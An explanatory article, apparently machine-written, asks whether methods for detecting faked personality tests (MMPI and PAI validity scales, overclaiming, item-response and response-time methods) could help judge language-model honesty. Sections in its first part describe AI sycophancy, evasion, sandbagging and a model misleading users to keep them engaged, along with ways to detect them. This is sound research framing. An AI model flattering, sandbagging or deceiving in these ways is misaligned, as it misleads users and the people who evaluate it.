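# Can methods for detecting faked personality tests help evaluate the honesty of language models?

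## What is response distortion, and what would it be in a language model?

Response distortion is answering a test or questionnaire, carelessly or on purpose, in a way that makes the scores misrepresent the respondent. It matters to anyone who acts on what people report about themselves, such as clinics, courts and employers. Many personality tests therefore contain validity scales, sets of items or scoring rules used to check whether the other scores can be meaningfully interpreted. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried related checks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

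In an invented example, a man applying for a job as a hotel receptionist takes a personality test and marks "true" beside the statement "I have never been annoyed with anyone". A student pastes a weak essay into a chatbot and mentions that she spent weeks on it, and the chatbot replies that her argument is compelling and needs only light polish. Both answers are hard to believe, but each has several possible explanations. The applicant may be lying to get the job, he may sincerely think of himself as unflappable, or he may have stopped reading the statements and marked "true" for all the rest. The chatbot may be a poor judge of essays, or its training may have favoured praise. We can't tell which explanation is right from the answers alone.

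### Careless, exaggerated and minimised answers

Psychologists first sort distorted answers by whether the content of the questions influenced them. University of Minnesota Press' *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015) does this for the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of 567 true-or-false items that psychologists use in settings such as court-ordered evaluations and employment screening. Some respondents leave items blank, answer at random or mark every item "true". These are forms of inconsistent responding, in which answers conflict with each other or ignore the questions' content. It can result from carelessness, poor reading or confusion, and some people do it deliberately.

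Over-reporting and under-reporting do depend on the content of the questions. An over-reporter invents problems or exaggerates real ones, while an under-reporter denies problems or plays them down. The MMPI materials describe unintentional forms of both. A very distressed patient who wants help may overstate symptoms without meaning to, and someone with strong psychological defences may leave out faults without noticing. The hotel applicant's answer looks like under-reporting, and one MMPI scale has a subscale for "patience and denial of irritability and anger". *Supernormal Respondents Report Fewer Immature and Neurotic Defenses Compared to Credible Respondents*, a study of 840 people, most of them students, suggests that people give implausibly healthy answers more to avoid a bad image than to build a good one.

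How often people distort their answers probably depends on what they stand to gain. Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment*, a test publisher's white paper, estimates that roughly 30 to 50 percent of applicants have misrepresented themselves in a hiring process at some point. In *Myths and realities*, Markle and Wang (2026) found that low-effort and biased answers were rare in a national study of college students who had little at stake. The two findings are not strictly comparable, because the first is about whether people have ever misrepresented themselves and the second is based on suspicious patterns in a single survey.

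### Impression management and self-deception

Socially desirable responding is a shift of answers towards what other people approve of, whether deliberate or not. Paulhus (1984), in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, argued that it has two parts. Impression management is deliberate and aimed at an audience. Self-deception is a flattering view of oneself that the respondent believes. Paulhus ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, on the desirability scales then in common use, and found two groups that fitted this description. In a further study, scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most when people answered publicly rather than anonymously.

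This work led to the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a questionnaire with separate items for each part. *Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (Noteborn, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2025) gives "I never take things that do not belong to me" as an impression-management item and "I am fully in control of my own fate" as a self-deception item. Paulhus recommended counting only the two most extreme answers on a seven-point scale, because ordinary people agree mildly with many such statements.

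An unusually virtuous person earns the same score on an impression-management scale as a liar. *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* (Dåderman, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) found that among 1,887 Swedish inmates, nurses, managers and other workers, impression-management scores correlated with agreeableness, conscientiousness and a trait called honesty-humility. It concluded that the scales capture real personality as well as distortion. The respondents were anonymous and had nothing to gain, so the result is weaker evidence about job applicants. But Dodaj's *Social Desirability and Self-Reports* had 200 students answer both honestly and as ideal applicants, and could not find separate conscious and unconscious components. Paulhus's own lab, in *Socially Desirable Responding*, calls the entanglement of style and content in these measures an unsolved problem. Conscious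 and unconscious distortion are clearly distinct as concepts, but they are hard to tell apart from a single set of answers. The comparison of anonymous with public answers worked because it changed the situation and recorded which answers changed.

### How a chat model comes to answer as it does

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, developers adjust the network on an enormous body of text until it predicts well. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers produce that behavior through post-training, which *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, divides into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, so that its answers take the right form. Preference tuning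 adjusts the model using a learned measure of quality. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that measure with a program, such as one that runs the model's code and checks whether it works.

Preference tuning is most directly relevant to the praised essay. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the common version, which *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) summarises, developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If people favour the flattering verdict on a weak essay even slightly more often than the candid one, the reward model learns that preference and training amplifies it, though nobody intended the model to flatter. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews evidence that both people and reward models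 sometimes choose a polished, agreeable answer over a correct one.

Verifiable rewards offer little help with tasks like essay writing, because a program cannot check whether an essay is good. For such tasks, some developers have another language model grade each answer against a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the training then depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

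Three more terms come up when researchers test chat models. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, and it can change behaviour without retraining. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, reported in the system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 that it had largely dealt with some worse answers about suicide and self-harm by editing the system prompt, while it worked on a training fix for later models. The reasoning trace is text in which many models work through the problem before giving a final answer. Researchers read it for signs of what produced the answer, though it may not be a faithful account. Internal activations are the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes text. Interpretability methods look for patterns in these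 numbers, and researchers can sometimes use them to tell what a model represents even when the output doesn't show it, which no questionnaire can do for a human respondent.

### Evasion, sycophancy and strategic dishonesty

Evasion is withholding relevant information (concealment) or hedging until the answer commits to nothing (equivocation). Many legitimate answers look similar, so *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for models that act through software tools, counts silence as concealment only if the model had the missing fact, the fact mattered, and leaving it out would give the user a false picture. It does not count politeness, brevity or real uncertainty as equivocation, or an open refusal as deception.

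Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user in ways that make answers less accurate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a response as sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the response moves towards the cue; and the move compromises independent judgement or needed correction. The student's remark about her weeks of work is a cue. Warm encouragement alongside a frank list of the essay's faults would meet the first two conditions but not the third. This definition is broader than older usage because an answer can be sycophantic without containing a false statement. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) shows that the word's meaning is unsettled. One research team, for example, replaced it with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper.

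A model that changes its answer when a user objects may have been uncertain from the start rather than flattering the user. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures conformity against the model's uncertainty.

Sycophancy also overlaps with evasion. The forms of sycophancy listed in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) include leaving out an uncomfortable caveat, signalling agreement through "balanced" phrasing, and deferring to the user where criticism was due. A chatbot whose only comment on the essay is that it is "thought-provoking" is being both sycophantic and evasive.

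Strategic dishonesty is misleading output that a model selects because it serves an objective. An example is sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. This label needs more evidence than the other two. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask for signs that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output for that reason. They illustrate the difficulty with a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack good information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have mixed or negative evidence but side with the user's apparent belief because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged.

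To tell these apart, Shi and colleagues look at reasoning traces, activations, and whether behaviour changes when the incentive to deceive changes. The last of these resembles Paulhus's comparison of anonymous and public answers. They also surveyed 50 benchmarks, which cover evasion much less than outright falsehood. All 50 test for invented content, but only nine test for omission and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

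### Honesty and accuracy

A model can be wrong without lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs are true, from honesty, which is whether its statements match its beliefs. Under the paper's definition, a model lies if its statement differs from its belief and is meant to make someone accept the statement. The paper measures belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a different one.

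Suppose a model consistently names Sydney as the capital of Australia. If it tells a user "Sydney", it is honest but mistaken. If the user insists on Canberra and the model gives in, but still answers "Sydney" when asked neutrally, it has said something true that it does not hold, which can be a lie by this definition. A test that judged honesty against an answer key would fail the first answer and pass the second.

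In practice, too, more accurate models are not necessarily more honest. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match in order) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Anyone who used accuracy scores to measure honesty would have wrongly judged the larger models more trustworthy.

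Such definitions are weakest on intent. Ren and colleagues build it into their scenarios, for instance by asking for a press statement that readers would take at face value, but do not test for it separately. Under a more workable definition, which leaves out motive, a model lies when its statement contradicts what independent evidence shows the model represents as true. This definition requires good evidence. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude ordinary mistakes and miscalculations, and do not accept a mismatch between the reasoning trace and the final answer as sufficient proof of deception.

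### How to score a detector

Researchers use the same few statistics to judge a detector, whatever it looks for. Suppose a psychologist gives a faking scale to 250 people, after telling 50 to fake and 200 to answer honestly. The honest group averages 50 points and the fakers average 68. Both groups have a standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, of 10. She flags everyone who scores about 63 or higher, which catches 35 of the fakers but also wrongly flags 20 honest people.

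| Statistic | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of fakers that the test flags | 35 of 50, or 0.70 |
| Specificity | Share of honest respondents that the test passes | 180 of 200, or 0.90 |
| False positive | An honest respondent whom the test flags | 20 people, a rate of 0.10 |
| Standardised effect size (*d*) | Difference between the group averages, divided by the standard deviation | (68 − 50) / 10 = 1.8 |
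| AUROC | Chance that a randomly chosen faker outscores a randomly chosen honest respondent | About 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80 |

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It runs from 0.5 for a test that does no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. It does not depend on where the psychologist puts the cut-off. Balanced accuracy prevents a test from scoring well just by putting everyone in the larger group. A test that flagged nobody would be right about 200 of the 250 people, or 80 percent, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as random guessing.

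As faking gets rarer, a larger share of flags are false positives. If only 10 of the 250 had faked, the same cut-off would flag 7 of them and 24 honest people, so more than three in four flags would be wrong. Hogrefe considers a method unfit for use if it penalises a meaningful share of truthful applicants. The same arithmetic applies to language models, except that a flag is often for a single answer rather than a respondent.

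### What could transfer

A job applicant may distort answers because a livelihood is at stake, and perhaps to protect a self-image, while any distortion in a chatbot's answers would come from its training. The comparison doesn't require these causes to be alike, because detection methods work on the answers. Researchers can ask the same question in two wordings, compare scores on two-option questions with the score expected from guessing, or check a claim against a record that could contradict it. A model can give the answers needed for each method, and researchers can analyse them with the same formulas.

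Only some inferences carry over from people to models. If a respondent affirms a statement and later denies it, the two answers cannot both be right, whether they came from a person or a model. But a scale built from rarely endorsed symptoms relies on knowing how seldom honest people endorse each item, and there is no agreed population of honest models from which to estimate that rate. Cut-off scores set for people have the same weakness. Contradictions can also have a cause in models that they don't have in people. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random from the computed probabilities, so the same question asked twice may get two different answers without any pressure or motive.

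Each design therefore needs to be tested on model answers that separate evidence has shown to be distorted or undistorted. The test should measure whether the pattern that marks distorted answers in people also marks them in the model, and with what error rates. A design can pass even if the model's distortion has an entirely different cause, so passing does not show that the human explanation applies to the model.

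## How do personality tests detect distorted answers?

Most tests that check for distorted answers use ordinary-looking items scattered among the others. Two clinical inventories use most of the known designs for such checks. The MMPI-3, the 2020 edition of the Minnesota inventory, has 335 true-or-false statements. Its manual, *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Manual for Administration, Scoring, and Interpretation* (Ben-Porath and Tellegen, 2020), defines ten validity scales, and psychologists also count the statements left unanswered. The Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI), which Leslie Morey published in 1991, has 344 statements, each with four possible answers from "false" to "very true".

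### Norms and T scores

A raw score is the number of statements that a respondent answered in the scored direction. Whether nine is a lot depends on what other people do. Test authors therefore give the inventory to a norm sample, a group resembling the population at large, and convert each raw score into a distance from that group's average. The MMPI-3's English-language sample consists of 810 men and 810 women. For the validity scales the conversion is the linear T score:

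*T* = 50 + 10 × (raw score − sample average) / sample standard deviation

An average respondent has a T score of 50, and every ten points above or below that is one standard deviation. Among the publisher's sample cases, Ben-Porath and Tellegen's *Interpretive Report* (2020) gives a T score of 36 to a man who claimed none of the rare virtues on the L scale, and Corey and Ben-Porath's *MMPI-3 Police Candidate Interpretive Report* (2020) gives 85 to a woman who claimed 12 of them. Each virtue therefore adds about four points, so the average member of the norm sample claimed between three and four, and the woman was three and a half standard deviations above average.

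Most of the clinical scales, which measure problems such as anxiety, use an adjusted version called the uniform T score. Raw scores cluster at the low end and tail off differently from scale to scale, so the same linear T score can be much rarer on one scale than on another. The adjustment makes a given T score mark about the same percentile on each of these scales. On the previous edition, the MMPI-2-RF, a uniform T score of 65 marks the 92nd percentile, according to *MMPI-2-RF Profiles in Child Custody Litigants*. The validity scales do not have this adjustment, so a 75 on one of them may be rarer than a 75 on another.

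### Unanswered items

The simplest check, Cannot Say, counts statements that the respondent left blank or marked both true and false. A high count may mean that the respondent is avoiding certain subjects, but poor reading, indecision, or statements that don't fit the person's life can also cause one. A blank adds nothing to a raw score, so skipping items makes scores artificially low.

The man in the sample case, Mr. J., was 44 and had come to a community mental health centre after a suicide attempt. He left 13 statements blank, including four from the 35-item F scale, which counts rarely given answers. His remaining answers gave him an F score of 66, below the 75 at which concern about over-reporting begins. Answering three of the four blanks in the scored direction would have raised his score to 75. Two of the four also counted towards a scale of family problems. He had been through two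 years of bitter divorce and custody proceedings, so he may have skipped those two because they were painful.

When a respondent has answered fewer than 90 percent of a scale's items, Ben-Porath and Tellegen treat the score as possibly too low. A high score can still indicate the problem the scale measures, but a normal score is not evidence that the problem is absent.

### Contradictory answers

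Inconsistency scales use pairs of statements. The MMPI-2's developers chose these pairs by examining the correlations among all of the test's items, according to the *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Technical Manual* (Ben-Porath and Tellegen, 2020). They kept a pair only if people's answers to the two statements were strongly correlated and the content of the statements made some combination of answers contradictory. The MMPI-3 has refined versions of these scales. Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN) measures random answering, True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) measures fixed answering, such as marking everything "true", and Combined Response Inconsistency (CRIN) covers both.

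The table shows how three respondents score on eight invented pairs of statements. One reads carefully, one answers by flipping a coin, and one marks every statement "true". T and F stand for "true" and "false", and × marks a contradiction.

| Invented pair | Careful reader | Coin flipper | All "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar content** | | | |
| I usually arrive early. / I tend to get to places ahead of time. | T T | T F × | T T |
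| I like cooking for other people. / Making meals for friends is a pleasure. | F F | F F | T T |
| Long drives tire me out. / Hours in a car leave me worn out. | T T | F T × | T T |
| I plan my weekends in advance. / By Thursday I know what I'll do on Saturday. | F T × | T T | T T |
| **Opposite content** | | | |
| I remember names well. / I forget most people's names. | T F | T T × | T T × |
| My home is usually tidy. / My home is usually a mess. | T F | F T | T T × |
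| I eat slowly. / I finish meals before most people do. | F T | F F × | T T × |
| I like loud music. / Loud music bothers me. | F T | T F | T T × |
| **Random answering:** contradictions on similar pairs | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Fixed answering:** "true" twice minus "false" twice, on opposite pairs | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4 |
| **Combined:** all contradictions | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who marks everything "true" looks consistent on the similar pairs, and only the opposite pairs reveal the habit. Someone who answers by coin flip may mark both statements "true" in one opposite pair and both "false" in another. These cancel out, so the fixed-answering score stays at zero while the random-answering score rises. The combined score flags both respondents but doesn't show which problem each has. Four pairs are too few for a real test, because one careless slip makes a respondent look halfway random. With 40 similar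 pairs, a coin flipper would contradict himself about 20 times, usually between 14 and 26, while a careful reader would do so two or three times.

The PAI's Inconsistency scale (ICN) has ten pairs of statements. Because each statement has four possible answers, the scale adds up the sizes of the discrepancies. Answering "very true" to one statement and "slightly true" to a nearly identical one adds two points, and answering "very true" and "false" adds three.

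Contradictory answers can come from confusion, poor reading, a real change of mind, or an answer sheet filled in one row off. Some statements that look like opposites can also both be false. For example, a person who eats at an average speed can truthfully deny both eating quickly and eating slowly.

Someone who lies consistently passes these checks. *Detecting Faking on a Personality Instrument Using Appropriateness Measurement* (Zickar and Drasgow, 1996) describes an experiment in which some people filled in the MMPI-2 answer sheet without seeing the questions, while others pretended to have a moderate or severe psychological disorder. VRIN identified the random group, but the pretenders' average scores did not differ from those of honest respondents, because the pretenders had read the statements and answered them consistently.

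### Rare answers

An infrequency scale counts answers that hardly anyone gives. For the MMPI-2-RF, Ben-Porath and Tellegen built the F scale from 32 statements to which no more than 10 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women in the norm sample gave the scored answer, so an average person gives about three such answers at most. Someone who gives 16 may be inventing symptoms, but answering true or false at random would also produce about 16. Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto (2018), in *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, add that people who aren't faking may also score high because they are confused by the items, have a low reading level or interpret their own experiences in a disordered way.

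Real illness also raises F, because answers that are rare in the general population can be common among patients. The printout for Mr. J. shows that 4.6 percent of the norm sample gave one answer on a hopelessness scale, compared with 28.3 percent of 233 men in outpatient care at community mental health centres. For one answer on a scale of general unhappiness, the figures were 11.3 and 50.6 percent.

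The Fp scale helps distinguish fakers from people who are ill by counting answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients. Suppose that 5 percent of the public and 30 percent of patients report one symptom, that 2 percent of the public and 3 percent of patients report another, and that half of fakers claim each. Fakers are ten times as likely as the public to report the first symptom, but less than twice as likely as patients, so it is little use in a clinic, where most people who aren't faking are ill. The second symptom is more useful there because fakers are about 17 times as likely as patients to report it.

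Psychologists read the F and Fp scales together. According to University of Minnesota Press' *MMPI-2 Training Slides* (2015), a high F score with an Fp score below 70 reflects severe disorder, distress or unintentional over-reporting, while an Fp score above 100 with normal scores on the inconsistency scales indicates intentional over-reporting. But these scores alone can't establish intent, because Fp shows that a person's answers are unusual for a patient, and a patient with a very unusual illness could give the same answers.

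Two MMPI-3 scales cover physical complaints. Infrequent Somatic Responses (Fs) began as a list of 16 bodily problems, each reported by no more than a quarter of the patients in several large medical samples. The Symptom Validity Scale (FBS) was developed from work with people suing over injuries. They usually present themselves as damaged rather than severely mentally disordered, so F tends to miss them. But people with many real symptoms can also score high on these scales. For that reason, *Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration*, a study at a clinic for people with cognitive complaints, planned to exclude only people with very extreme F scores, and nobody scored that high.

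The Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI) has an infrequency scale, whose statements are unrelated to illness and get the same answer from nearly everybody. An invented example is "I own more than thirty umbrellas". Someone faking the test has no reason to give the unusual answer, so a high score suggests carelessness or confusion.

A combination of answers can also be rare. Walczyk and colleagues describe methods that count symptoms that are individually common in patients but seldom occur together. Other methods check for popular misconceptions about mental illness, or for an implausible number of symptoms that the person calls "unbearable". All of these methods rely on fakers not knowing what real patients report.

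Answers that were once rare can become common, however. The original MMPI's norm sample consisted mainly of visitors to the University of Minnesota Hospital in the 1930s, most of them rural people with about eight years of schooling. When the MMPI-2's developers collected a national sample in the 1980s, the answers that counted toward the F scale were no longer rare for several of the old statements. The developers kept those statements for continuity, and the scale detected distorted answers less well until the next edition replaced it.

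### Uncommon virtue and perfect adjustment

The MMPI's L scale, Uncommon Virtues, is meant to count answers like that of the hotel applicant who claimed never to have been annoyed with anyone. Each of its statements concerns a minor fault that most people admit to or a good habit that few people keep up. A person may truthfully deny one of these faults or claim one of these habits, but a long series of such answers is unlikely to be true. The K scale, Adjustment Validity, counts claims of unusually good mental health, such as the invented "Nothing that happens at work ever upsets me". A high L score suggests that a person is hiding ordinary faults, and a high K score suggests that they are hiding distress.

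The MMPI's developers chose the original L statements by reasoning about what hardly anyone could honestly claim, and the K statements by looking for answers that separated people with known disorders but normal-looking scores from people with no disorder. Ben-Porath and Tellegen later ran a factor analysis on the items of five under-reporting scales, and the items fell into two groups that matched L and K. On the old L scale every scored answer was "false", so a person who marked "false" throughout the test appeared implausibly virtuous. To correct this, Ben-Porath and Tellegen included three statements in the MMPI-2-RF version for which the scored answer is "true".

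A strict or traditional upbringing can raise L, and a person who is truly well adjusted will score high on K. Self-deception can also raise both scores. The case in Corey and Ben-Porath shows how hard these causes can be to tell apart. Ms. F., an applicant to a small rural police department, scored 85 on L and 71 on K, both high by general norms. High K scores were rather common among 1,924 police candidates, presumably because the job attracts steady people and all the candidates wanted it. Her L score was unusual even among them, as only 1.9 percent claimed as many virtues.

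Corey and Ben-Porath advise comparing the test-taker's answers about checkable matters with her records. Her references described her as rule-abiding and never late, and nothing in her file contradicted her account of her history. She came across as rigid in her interview. Her L score could mean that she was unusually dutiful, had little insight into herself, or was trying to make a good impression.

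On the PAI, the Positive Impression Management scale (PIM) counts denials of small, common shortcomings, so a high score can have the same innocent explanations as a high score on L. The Defensiveness Index (DEF) has no statements of its own. It counts how many of eight patterns appear in the scores on other scales. These patterns, such as one scale scoring well above another, occurred more often when people had been told to make a good impression than when they had answered honestly. This makes it harder for respondents to work out what is being checked, since they would have to know how the scores normally relate to one another. A confident, healthy person may still show several of the patterns by chance.

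### Answers that go with poor effort

Psychologists often give disability claimants tests of effort, which look like memory tests but are so easy that most people with real impairments pass. To build the Response Bias Scale (RBS), Gervais and colleagues (2007), whose work Ben-Porath and Tellegen summarise, compared the MMPI answers of claimants who passed such tests with those of claimants who failed. They kept the 28 items that best separated the two groups, without using a theory of what fakers would claim. A high RBS score means that a person answers like those who failed, and psychologists take it as a sign of exaggerated memory complaints.

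The scale measures only how closely a person's answers resemble those of claimants who failed the effort tests, so it has every weakness of that original comparison. If some claimants failed because of exhaustion, pain or severe impairment, their answers still helped to choose the items. A depressed person who sincerely believes their memory is failing may also give many of the same answers.

The same method produced the Superlative Self-Presentation scale, an under-reporting scale for the MMPI-2. Its developers selected statements that job applicants endorsed more often than the anonymous norm sample did. They assumed the applicants were trying to look good, but people who apply for demanding jobs may also be healthier than average. The comparison cannot separate the effect of better health from the effect of trying to look good.

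### Why validity comes first

Psychologists examine these scales first, because a test's scores are informative only if the respondent has read, understood and accurately answered the statements. Ohio University's *MMPI-3 Interpretive Worksheet* has users begin every written report with threats to validity and leave the remaining scores uninterpreted if the answers are invalid.

Psychologists also read the validity scales in order, checking for inconsistency before over-reporting and under-reporting. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would give about half of the scored answers on F and half of those on L. Judging by the two sample cases, their T scores would be about 95 on F and 65 on L. A psychologist who skipped the inconsistency scales might conclude that this person was exaggerating illness while claiming to be rather virtuous.

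The direction of the distortion determines which other scores are still usable. A high F score casts doubt on high scores for problems. A high L score makes low scores for problems uninterpretable, while high ones are usable but may understate the problem. Ms. F. scored high for social avoidance even though she described herself as virtuous, so that result was still usable, but her normal anxiety scores were little evidence that she wasn't anxious.

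Researchers often turn these judgements into fixed rules. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance*, which used the MMPI-2-RF, excluded patients with invalid inconsistency scores and counted scores of 80 or more on L, or 70 or more on K, as "definite" under-reporting. Scores like Ms. F.'s would exceed both limits, but they can't establish definite under-reporting when the person's records agree with her account.

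### Claiming to know things that do not exist

The virtue scales cannot show whether a claim is true, but the overclaiming technique, which Paulhus and colleagues developed, can. Respondents rate how familiar they are with a list of items such as people, books and scientific terms. Most of the items are real, but the researchers invented some, and nobody can know anything about those.

Researchers analyse the ratings with signal detection theory, a method for separating accuracy from a general readiness to answer "yes". They compute the proportion of real entries that a person claims to know (*H*) and the proportion of invented ones (*F*). A function written *z* converts each proportion into standard deviation units of a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Two scores follow:

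accuracy = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias = [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Suppose Ana claims to know 80 percent of the real entries and 20 percent of the invented ones, while Ben claims 90 and 60 percent. Ana scores 1.7 for accuracy and 0 for bias, and Ben scores 1.0 and 0.8. Ben claims more of the real entries, but he also claims so many invented ones that his accuracy is lower. Unlike a virtue scale, the technique does not penalise people for being exceptional, because someone who knows every real entry can still reject the invented ones.

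In a 1984 study that Zickar and Drasgow describe, researchers asked applicants for a variety of jobs about their experience with work tasks, some of which were invented. Almost half of the applicants claimed experience with at least one invented task, and those applicants also exaggerated their experience with real tasks.

People can also get a high bias score without meaning to deceive. They may confuse an invented name with a real one that it resembles, and a well-read person may know more real names to confuse it with. Someone who ticks "familiar" for every entry without reading also gets a high score. A claim to be familiar with an invented entry is false, but the person making it may not know that.

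### Choosing between equally attractive statements

Another approach is to make faking less useful. In a matched forced-choice test, the respondent must pick which of two or more about equally flattering statements describes them best. An invented pair might be "I finish what I start" and "I put nervous people at ease". To match the statements, judges rate how desirable each one sounds, and test designers group those with similar ratings. An applicant who wants to look good can't agree with everything, and no option is the obvious choice.

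A forced-choice test asks people to choose between statements matched to sound equally good, then counts how often they pick the statements for each trait. This format limits distortion, but it usually has no separate faking score, so it doesn't identify who tried to distort their answers. The statements must also sound equally good in the situation where people take the test. Two statements may sound equally good to students in a laboratory, but an applicant for a hotel reception job can guess that the employer would prefer someone who calms nervous guests. A high score for warmth may then reflect a real trait or a good guess about the job.

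Simple scoring can also hide differences between people. In a test with 30 pairs, each choice gives a point to one trait instead of another, so everyone's points add up to 30. A person who is extremely diligent and extremely kind may split the choices evenly and get the same scores as a person who is neither. Newer statistical models recover some of the difference between such people, but they need many well-chosen statements.

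### Improbable patterns

A validity scale needs extra items, but the answers to ordinary items may already contain signs of faking. People distort their answers less when somebody could check them, so a faker may exaggerate on some statements and stay honest on others. Zickar and Drasgow looked for this unevenness with item response theory, a family of models that give the probability of each answer from the respondent's level of a trait. In their simplest model, the probability of giving the scored answer is

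*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−1.7*a*(*θ* − *b*)])

where *θ* is the person's level of the trait, *b* is the level at which the probability reaches one half, and *a* is how sharply it rises around that point. For a faker, they assumed that *θ* was half a unit higher on items that are easy to fake and unchanged on the rest. They then divided the probability of the person's whole set of answers under the faking model by its probability under the honest model. A large ratio is evidence of faking.

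For example, a person at *θ* = 0 answers four items with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, two of them easy to fake. An honest respondent has a 0.50 chance of giving the scored answer to each item. A faker has a 0.70 chance on the two fakeable items and a 0.50 chance on the others. If the person gives the scored answer only to the two fakeable items, the ratio is (0.70 × 0.70) / (0.50 × 0.50), or about 2, so the pattern is about twice as likely under the faking model. If the person gives it only to the other two, the ratio is about 0.4. A real respondent's *θ* is unknown, so the full calculation averages over its plausible values. It also uses many more items.

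Zickar and Drasgow tested the method on a personality inventory that the US Army had given to recruits. They fitted the honest model to 3,000 recruits who had taken the test in the ordinary way. To find the fakeable items, they compared a small group that had answered honestly with another that had been coached to look good. By this measure, an average of 41 percent of the items on each scale were fakeable. The method relies on the contrast between fakeable items and the rest, so there is little to detect when only a few items are fakeable. If nearly all of them are, a faker looks like an honest person with a high level of the trait.

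An improbable pattern may also come from someone who marked their answers one row off on the answer sheet, or whose traits combine in an unusual way. The method found more fakers than a conventional desirability scale when the researchers allowed very few false positives, but they judged both too weak for most practical uses.

### Response time and mouse movement

Process measures record how a person answers. Lying is usually thought to slow people down, either because it takes extra mental work to suppress the true answer and choose a better one, or because they fear being caught. *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires* (Mazza, Monaro and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2016 meta-analysis in which fakers were slower than honest respondents by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. If response times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen faker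 would be slower than a randomly chosen honest respondent only about 56 percent of the time. The difference in speed was reliable only when people accepted a statement rather than rejecting it.

Mouse tracking also captures hesitation. The software records the cursor's position 60 to 75 times a second as the person moves it from a start button to "true" or "false", then measures how far the path strays from a straight line. In earlier experiments where people lied about their biographies, the cursor first drifted towards the honest answer before turning to the dishonest one.

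Mazza and colleagues had 120 young women answer several under-reporting scales from personality tests twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job they wanted. Half of the women had to answer as quickly as possible. When faking, the women scored higher on the scales, and on the L scale they took longer and moved the mouse along wider paths. The effects were small, and results on the other scales were mixed. Time pressure made no significant difference to the scores, although some earlier studies had found that it exaggerates faking.

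Slow answers can also come from careful thought, distraction, stiff hands or little experience with computers. In the experiment's first sample, only the instructions for faking included a warning that the questionnaire could detect faking. Some of the extra time may have come from this warning, which could make an honest person hesitate too. The researchers corrected this flaw when they recruited a second sample.

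## How accurate are validity scales?

To measure a validity scale's accuracy, researchers need people whose honesty they can judge without the scale. In a simulation design, they tell some people to fake and compare them with people who answer honestly. In a known-groups design, they study people who have real reasons to fake, such as defendants or disability claimants, and use independent evidence to sort them into probable fakers and honest respondents.

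### Simulated and suspected fakers

In a simulation study, researchers know who faked because they told some participants to fake. But many of these participants are students who lose nothing if they are caught, and they may exaggerate more crudely than someone whose disability pension depends on being believed. A healthy student who pretends to be depressed will also differ from an honest healthy student in many of the same ways that a depressed patient does, so only a comparison with patients shows whether a scale can distinguish pretence from illness.

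People in known groups have real incentives, but nobody can be certain which of them faked. Darzi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, reviewed 44 studies of people whom insurers or employers had sent for an outside medical opinion. They found no single reliable and valid criterion for exaggeration. Most studies used checklists that combine clinical signs with test results, and the checklists differ in strictness. One research team required at least two of four signs. Another required only one of six, one of which was having a paid job. That team classified 67 percent of the 42 people it studied, who all had memory complaints, as exaggerating, the highest rate in the review.

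The independent evidence of faking used to judge a validity scale is often another test. For example, *The Comparative Capacity of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory–2* reports how well the MMPI scales picked out suspected malingerers among 742 disability claimants. A separate malingering test determined which claimants were suspected. If two tests mistake the same unusual patients for fakers, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are.

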